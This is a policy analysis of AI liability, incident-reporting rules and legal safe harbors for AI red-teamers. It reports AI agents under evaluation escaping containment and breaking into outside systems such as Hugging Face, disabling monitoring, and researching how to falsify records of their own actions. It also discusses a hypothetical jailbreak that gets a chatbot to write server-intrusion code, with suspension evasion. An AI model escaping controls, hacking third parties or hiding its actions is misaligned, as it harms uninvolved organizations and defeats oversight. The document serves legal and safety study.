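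The two precedents they cite don't remove that difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a trial court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had unintentionally caused damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send its update, so the access was deliberate even though the results were unplanned. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to keep its agents in. A prosecutor could argue that a company accepts the break-ins if it continues a test after learning that its agents are getting out, but no court has ruled on that argument.

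President Trump ordered the Attorney General in June 2026 to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. His order may lead to more prosecutions, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

California's hacking law is somewhat broader, because it also covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI under that law on September 29. The nonprofit also relies on a California statute, in force since January, that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The nonprofit apparently still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*,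 it claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorized access. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the Act may not cover a company that is merely negligent or reckless in releasing or containing an AI system. Daniel Cuthbert was convicted under section 1 for a deliberate request to a charity website, even though it got him nothing. Oddly, a company whose agents broke into the same website and took its donors' details might have committed no section 1 offense if it had only been careless.

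Responsibility is also hard to assign when several organizations run a test together. One outside partner built all the evaluations in which Anthropic's four incidents happened. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the partner in the first three as Irregular, and reported Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet. In a lawsuit, each company could say that the other was supposed to close the connection. They could agree in advance on who pays, but that contract wouldn't stop a victim from suing both.

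### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, so he may not have to prove that OpenAI meant to break into anything. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

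Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it had misled the public about how well it controlled its experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government health databases. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

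A company could avoid most of these allegations by testing more carefully. Bonta's objection that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting with its models is more worrying for evaluators, because any laboratory may have to do that to measure a dangerous ability. If a court treated removing safeguards as misconduct in itself, however well the company had contained the test, it would discourage some of the most useful evaluations.

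The complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Bonta cites the company's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade as evidence that it understood the danger. OpenAI itself gave his office the figure of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. He also mentions its October report that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

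But keeping quiet might not have been safer. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents. He says the company answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

### Safer tests or fewer tests?

Companies have a strong reason to contain their tests if they have to pay for the damage. Both OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls after the July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI said its new security measures had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused costly delays to its research. Both companies began this work before either lawsuit, so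 bad publicity and alarm at their own models may explain it better than liability.

The opposite incentive is to avoid finding out. Suppose a company suspects that some of its old tests reached outside systems. If it searches its records and discloses an incident, it expects to lose S in lawsuits and canceled contracts. If it doesn't search, there is a chance r that someone else discovers the incident, which would then cost the company a larger amount, L, because it looks negligent or dishonest. Searching is cheaper if

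r × L > S

With S at $20 million and L at $100 million, the company gains by searching only if the chance of discovery, r, is above 20%. That chance may be low. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't detected the intrusions. A legislature can raise L with penalties for concealment, lower S with lenient treatment of prompt reports, and raise r with outside audits.

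*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) discusses a similar danger, the "strategic overlooking" of risks. It credits nuclear energy rules with preventing this and recommends comprehensive safety documentation for frontier AI. The comparison shows how regulators might respond, but it doesn't measure how often AI companies avoid looking for risks.

Liability could make companies test less. The largest developers can't stop testing, because California requires them to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and the EU requires adversarial testing. But they could run weaker tests, for instance by leaving some safeguards on. Smaller companies and independent evaluators often have no legal duty to test, so they are more likely to give up a risky project. Anthropic has also set requirements that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This is a sensible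 response to its accidents, though small evaluators may struggle to qualify.

Ignorance is a limited legal defense. Bonta blames OpenAI for missing some warning signs and ignoring others. Mishcon de Reya expects the publicity about Hugging Face to make it harder for the next company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such an accident.

The fear that companies will write less down is only partly convincing. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan to reduce safeguards to first document the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. Such a record can help rebut a claim of recklessness. This advice suits a company that took the risks seriously, but if an engineer warned that the environment was insecure and a manager overruled her, the record would support the claim.

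Deleting records after an accident is risky for a company. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). But OpenAI couldn't preserve records it had never kept. Anthropic found its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts, and it later searched about 481 million of them. A company that routinely deleted its transcripts after a month would have had none from January to search.

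The best direct evidence that companies might disclose less comes from the outside investigators at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR depends on good relations with AI companies for this kind of access. The investigators were therefore under some pressure to be gentle, even though OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation.

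So far, the companies have continued to disclose incidents. OpenAI published its report on disabled monitoring in October, after the nonprofit sued. But Anthropic announced its first three incidents in July, before either suit. California sued only in November, so it is too early to know how liability will affect what companies disclose.

### What companies have to report

Mandatory reporting could prevent companies from profiting by staying silent. But the existing rules depend heavily on how much harm an incident caused, and an evaluation may reveal a serious danger while causing little harm.

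California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most parts of the definition require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and developers don't have to inform the public.

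One part of the law's definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That part exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. If this deception also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI arguably had to report the incident. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois and concluded that it was "far from clear" whether OpenAI had to do so.

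LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did inform the European Union's AI Office. But LawAI doubts that the EU's rules reliably require such reports. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It also excludes much of the testing before a model reaches the market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

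The FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in Congress, would close part of this gap. It would require reports within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve no actual harm. This kind of rule suits tests better because the government would learn about an escape before one injured anybody. It could also produce many reports of trivial escapes, such as a model reaching a public web page and doing nothing there.

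A report is also of limited use if nobody investigates it. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency access to the AI system and its documentation. The agency could then require all relevant developers, not only the one that had the accident, to improve their security. METR wants independent researchers to find out whether a model's training caused its misbehavior and whether the planned repairs would work. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

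In August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for break-ins during training and evaluation, though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported an expert's view that the change could also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors may be less able to afford the controls. That is a reason to scale the requirement to the danger of the test. Even so, the proposal addresses a weakness in reporting laws, because a company can't report an escape it never noticed.

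## How can an AI law protect testing without sheltering attackers?

Legislators have six main ways to protect people who test AI models, and no single one covers every risk an independent researcher faces. Small changes to the wording of a frontier AI law may make companies less likely to refuse testers, but they give testers no rights. A defense in the hacking laws or a limit on lawsuits would give testers rights, but it wouldn't restore a suspended account. Attackers could gain much more from rules that give testers special access to a model than from a ban on breach-of-contract suits, since few attackers fear being sued.

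### A test case

Suppose a researcher with no employer or university behind her gets a public chatbot to write a program that breaks into a common type of hospital server. The server software is free to download, so she installs it on her own computer and confirms that the program works. The company that runs the chatbot then suspends her account. She reports the problem, hears nothing, and opens a second account to see whether the chatbot still gives the same help. It does, and 90 days after her report she publishes a description of the problem that leaves out the prompt.

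She can legally attack her own computer, because she can authorize the attack herself. Her prompts probably broke the company's terms, so it could sue her for breach of contract if it could show a loss. Opening the second account was riskier under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the company had already shut her out. Section 1201 poses less risk, since the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that it probably doesn't prohibit jailbreak prompts or new accounts.

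### Rewording the frontier AI law

Connecticut counts an incident as a cyberattack only if the access is "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". If a law requiring safety frameworks used this wording, companies would no longer have to plan for tests that a system's owner has approved. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends that other states copy the wording. They should leave out Connecticut's further requirement of damage or disruption, which would exclude data theft.

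The definition doesn't help a company recognize authorized requests, and it works only when the harm is entering a system without permission. Nobody owns a pathogen the way a hospital owns its server, so nobody can authorize a question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

A real attack would fit the definition even if the attacker claimed to have permission, so the company would still have to plan for people who lie about having it.

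disclose.io proposes adding a sentence to each bill declaring that "nothing in this act requires" a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is authorized to test. disclose.io expects legislators' staff to object that the bills don't require this anyway. It agrees, but argues that the sentence would still change behavior, because a company's lawyers could cite it when an auditor asks why the model answers requests that look like hacking.

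The clause would be less useful after an attack. A company might help a man who said he owned a server, then learn that he was a thief. His project wouldn't count as good-faith research, so the clause wouldn't cover the company's decision to help him. In the earlier example, a company began refusing requests when a law raised the cost of helping an attacker from $10,000 to $30,000. This clause would leave that cost at $30,000.

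A stronger version would protect the company's honest mistakes:

> A developer does not violate this act by allowing a use if, after checks suited to the danger, it reasonably believed the use was authorized research.

Some companies would use the cheapest check they could defend, such as asking users to tick a box. The words "suited to the danger" would let an attorney general argue that a ticked box is not enough for a model that can attack hundreds of hospitals.

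disclose.io's sentence also covers only tests of systems other than the model. The researcher had permission to attack her own server, but the company never gave her permission to test its chatbot. A court or a cautious lawyer might even infer that the act *does* require companies to stop research that the sentence leaves out. The Copyright Office had a similar worry when it refused an exemption for AI research. Adding good-faith evaluation of the model itself to the clause would solve this problem.

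### A statutory defense

The frontier AI laws don't make testing a crime, so a defense for testers belongs in the hacking laws. It could read:

> It is a defense that the accused acted solely to find, confirm or report a security flaw or dangerous behavior in an AI model, did no more than was necessary, took reasonable care to avoid harm, and promptly reported the result to someone able to fix the flaw or behavior.

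The words "or a dangerous behavior of an AI model" are needed because the Department of Justice's charging policy, like most existing protections, covers only security flaws. A chatbot that helps people break into hospitals may have no security flaw in the usual sense, since nobody has entered the company's systems or stolen its data.

The defense would matter most for the researcher's second account. A prosecutor would argue that she didn't need to open it, because she had already found and reported the problem. She would answer that she had no other way to learn whether the public was still in danger. A more precise law could settle this in advance, for instance by allowing a new account only if the company hasn't answered an appeal within 30 days.

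Legislators also have to decide who must prove whether the accused acted in good faith. A researcher who kept poor records may be convicted if the accused has to prove it, but a thief with a plausible story may go free if prosecutors have to disprove it in every case. A compromise is to make the accused produce some evidence, such as a dated research plan or a copy of their report, before prosecutors have to disprove the claim.

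The defense does not protect testers from lawsuits or suspensions. A state can add it to its own hacking law, but only Congress can add it to the CFAA.

### Immunity from civil suits

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, bases its main proposal for legal protection on the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would create a safe harbor for research on social media platforms. According to the memo, the bill probably leaves out the services through which people use AI models. The memo recommends that Congress include them.

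It supplies no wording for that change. Its draft text covers a separate recommendation, which is to expand a Defense Department bug bounty from security flaws to "unsafe model behaviors". A bounty gives people a reason to test the models it covers, but it wouldn't stop a company from suing over other tests. Immunity could read:

> A developer may not sue a person for good-faith research on its model, or for publishing the results, if the person met the conditions in this section.

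The argument for putting this protection in a statute is that companies have been slow to promise it voluntarily. Several indicated to Klyman and colleagues that they wouldn't change their practices until the government made them. Legal departments avoid risk, and a company that promises not to sue gives up a legal option for an uncertain benefit.

The memo is less convincing on safety. It says that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks", but in 2026 AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. Immunity should therefore block lawsuits only from the developer of the tested model. If the researcher's program had escaped from her computer and damaged a real hospital's records, the hospital should still have been able to sue her.

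Developers could fairly object that some people will copy trade secrets and call it research. An AI law could borrow a standard from the Year 2000 Act and let a developer sue only if it had clear and convincing evidence of bad faith. Researchers would have less certainty, but developers could still sue a competitor posing as a tester. As with the criminal defense, a state could limit suits under its own contract law but not suits under the CFAA.

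### What developers could promise

A company can protect testers of its own models without waiting for a legislature. Under the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues drafted, it would promise not to sue, and would also make known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else took her to court. Under their technical safe harbor, the company would:

- make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research
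- not limit research because the results may hurt its interests
- offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and restore accounts that it suspended by mistake

In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service, and stop testing if they came across other people's data. They would usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days after reporting it.

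Only this one of the six options was designed to deal with the researcher's suspended account. If her appeal succeeded, she wouldn't need a second account.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported a safe harbor of this kind in June 2025. It cited the number and independence of outside testers as advantages, as well as their diversity, since developers' own staff often differ from the people AI harms most. It also called for a way to send findings to everyone they affect. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so the researcher's discovery may concern several companies. To try her prompt on three rival chatbots, she would need a promise from each developer too. California's legislators followed much of the report's advice on transparency in SB 53 but left out the protection for testers.

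#### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside testers, turned the idea into standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include the chatbot's help with hacking. A company that adopts it treats such research as authorized, waives the terms of service that would interfere with it, and promises not to sue or report the researcher.

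HackerOne tells companies that they shouldn't decide on their own whether someone acted in good faith, and that they can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult best practices and standards. That is better than leaving the decision to the company, but its framework doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute.

The statement also does not explicitly mention suspensions. The researcher could argue that a company contradicts itself if it waives a rule and then suspends her for breaking it, but she would have no appeal procedure.

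Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's framework, and the announcement named none that had adopted it, while HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default in new programs. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research through their own programs.

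Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the entries for both safe harbors are blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026. The policy excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the policy in good faith, but reserves the "sole determination" of whether they did. It also asks them not to reveal a flaw until it gives written permission, and sets no deadline for giving it. This one program doesn't show how many other companies have adopted HackerOne's wording.

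OpenAI (2026) started a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. The company may still reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy, so the researcher has some chance of a reward. The bounty also covers ways of evading suspensions, so the method she used to open her second account might be more likely to qualify than what she found with the first.

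These programs improve on the situation that Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) described, in which no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But they still exclude much of the work that independent red-teamers do. The main objection to relying on promises is that each company chooses what to exclude and can usually change its policy for future tests.

A legislature could require large developers to publish a policy on outside research but let them decide what it says. disclose.io wants companies to write down what a researcher must do to count as "vetted", so that people with no institutional affiliation can qualify. NIST's draft guidance already recommends a safe harbor for outside safety researchers who act in good faith.

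### A duty to admit outside evaluators

A law could also require developers to let outsiders test their models. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that includes such a rule, with evaluations at least every 120 days. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version has no AI provisions and that negotiators were still working on the bill in early December. If the two chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027, the bill dies.

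Anthropic has pitched a federal version to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

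Under this draft, companies could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the evaluators' independence. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators and help assign them to audits. If companies couldn't choose their evaluators, the evaluators would have less reason to please them.

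A duty of this kind would do little for the researcher, who isn't a registered evaluator. It might make her discovery unnecessary, because an evaluator with early access could have found the problem before the public did. But a small number of evaluators with fixed assignments will miss some problems. A less demanding duty would help her more: requiring companies to answer a safety report from anyone within, say, 14 days. She opened the second account only because the company didn't reply.

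### How the options compare

The table applies each option to the researcher's project, using the wording suggested above.

| Option | Her prompts | The test on her computer | The suspension | The second account | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization in the definition | No protection | Not an attack the company must plan for | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Clause on what the act doesn't require | Company may allow them, if the clause covers tests of the model | Company may help with it | Company may restore her account but needn't | No protection | No protection |
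| Statutory defense | Acquittal, if she is charged | Not needed | No protection | Acquittal, if a court finds it necessary | Rarely needed |
| Civil immunity | Developer can't sue | Not needed | No protection | Developer can't sue, if the conditions allow new accounts | Developer can't sue |
| Developer's legal and technical promise | Developer won't sue | Not needed | Account restored on appeal | Not needed if the appeal works | Developer won't sue if she waited |
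| Access for evaluators | Only if she qualifies | Not needed | Only if she qualifies | Only if she qualifies | Depends on the evaluator's contract |

To protect all five parts of her project, a legislature would need to provide a defense, civil immunity and a right to appeal a suspension. No American frontier AI law contains a right to appeal. A company has to be able to cut off a dangerous user immediately, so the law should let it suspend users before hearing their appeals.

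### Credentials or conduct?

A law can protect only people who hold a credential, or anyone who meets certain standards of conduct. British officials have considered limiting their new defense to about 300 accredited people, and a New York bill would require accreditation for those who verify companies' compliance. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on a proposal for social media research, prefer to set conditions on how people use access rather than restrict who gets it.

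A law that protects only accredited testers would discourage some of the people the state most needs to hear from. Credentials are quick to check, and accredited testers risk losing them if they misbehave, but people often discover dangers in chatbots by accident and can't get accredited retroactively. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Unaffiliated testers are one of the few other sources of evidence.

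Whether an AI law should judge testers by their conduct or their credentials depends on when someone has to decide. A court decides after the testing, when it can read a researcher's messages and see whether she reported the problem. A company deciding whether to remove a model's safeguards for a customer knows only who the customer is and what she says she will do. It therefore makes sense to protect anyone who behaved well from prosecution and lawsuits, but to require credentials or a background check for special access.

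Whether testers should be screened also depends on how dangerous a successful test could be. OpenAI's program on biological risks pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, but only selected applicants can take part. A successful test there could produce instructions for making a weapon, and punishing an attacker who had posed as a researcher wouldn't make those instructions secret again. Testing a chatbot for biased housing advice doesn't require such screening.

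Longpre and colleagues suggest a way to screen researchers without leaving the choice to AI companies. Universities, nonprofits or a government research program would approve researchers, give them access through the organization's own keys, and take responsibility for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics. An organization that is responsible for misuse may also turn away researchers it doesn't know, so they could still lack access.

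### How to stop impostors

The volume of appeals alone makes it difficult to separate testers from attackers. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. At ten minutes each, reviewing the appeals would occupy about 64 people full-time for six months. The figures don't show how many of the banned users were researchers, but if claiming to be one improved a user's chances of getting a ban reversed, many more would claim it.

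If 1,000 suspended users say they are researchers and 100 of them are, a reviewer who judges nine out of ten cases correctly would restore the accounts of 90 researchers and 90 impostors.

Now suppose the company considers only users who filed a short research plan before starting, and that 80% of the researchers but only 5% of the impostors filed one. The same reviewer would accept 72 researchers and four or five impostors. Because of the rule, 18 researchers would lose their accounts, including people who found a problem by chance and had no plan to file. A company could accept a late plan within a day of the discovery, much as Belgium gives researchers 24 hours to report a flaw. More impostors would then qualify, but they would have to decide within a day whether to file, and filing would leave a record.

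Conditions for legal protection work best when researchers can meet them easily but attackers would have to give up what they want. Reporting a flaw takes a researcher one email, but an attacker who reports it may lose the use of it, because the company may repair it. Promising to keep no personal data is no burden to a researcher, but it rules out what a data thief wants. Asking for money in return for silence should end the protection, as it does under HackerOne's definition. Requiring a degree or membership in a professional body excludes many researchers without making an attack any less profitable.

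These conditions protect less well against the misuse of dangerous information than of stolen data. An impostor who wants the program that breaks into hospitals has it as soon as the chatbot answers. He can then report the jailbreak, meet every condition and use the program anyway. A safe harbor should therefore protect the test but not a later attack. It also needn't require companies to switch off a model's filters. The technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues drafted would keep a researcher from losing her account over a good-faith test, but the model could still refuse her requests. An attacker who abused this protection would mostly gain more attempts, and companies could limit how many he gets.

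An AI law needs a separate rule for when researchers may publish the flaws they find. Klyman and colleagues argue that adversaries will find flaws anyway and that "security through obscurity has long been disproven". That is a good reason not to keep a flaw secret forever, but it doesn't rule out a delay. The researcher gave the company 90 days before publishing and left out the prompt. If she had posted the prompt on the first day, thousands of people could have used it before the company could act. A fixed period is better for both sides than Anthropic's rule, under which a company can postpone publication indefinitely by not responding.

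### Review, updates and expiry

Any wording chosen in 2026 will probably become outdated. According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. Legislators can also plan for mistakes by including reviews, powers to update the law and expiry dates.

SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes every year to key definitions of which models and developers the law covers. The agency could do this without asking whether companies had refused legitimate testers. For the review to be useful, the agency would have to ask testers themselves, including independent ones. Britain's 2004 review of its hacking law, by contrast, looked only for criminals whom the law had missed. The legislature could also commit to voting on the recommendations within a fixed time, since a review changes nothing unless someone acts on it.

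Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to be able to adjust which models and developers a law covers and what they must report. It argues that annual recommendations for updating the law may be enough in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress, which can take years to fix a law even when nearly everyone agrees on the change.

An agency with the power to change the protections for testers could also use it to restrict them. Congress could prevent this by letting the agency widen the protections on its own but requiring a new law to narrow them. The power also has to be broad enough to solve the problem. The Librarian of Congress, for example, can grant exemptions for breaking digital locks, but not for distributing the tools needed to break them.

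Expiry dates force legislators to look at a law again. But while the end of a ban lets people do what it prohibited, the end of a protection exposes the people it covered to the old legal risks.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from certain lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats. Congress had set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down much of the federal government. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. During the gap, companies could no longer count on the protection when they shared warnings, even though Congress had not decided against such sharing.

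The researcher would be in a worse position than those companies, because her project took more than 90 days and she has no legal department to follow the budget negotiations. A legislature that wants an expiry date should attach it to the restrictions, such as a duty that leads companies to refuse testers, and let the protections continue until it repeals them. If a protection has to be temporary, it should still cover any test that began before the deadline. The Year 2000 Act similarly protected statements companies made before its deadline, even if the lawsuit came later.
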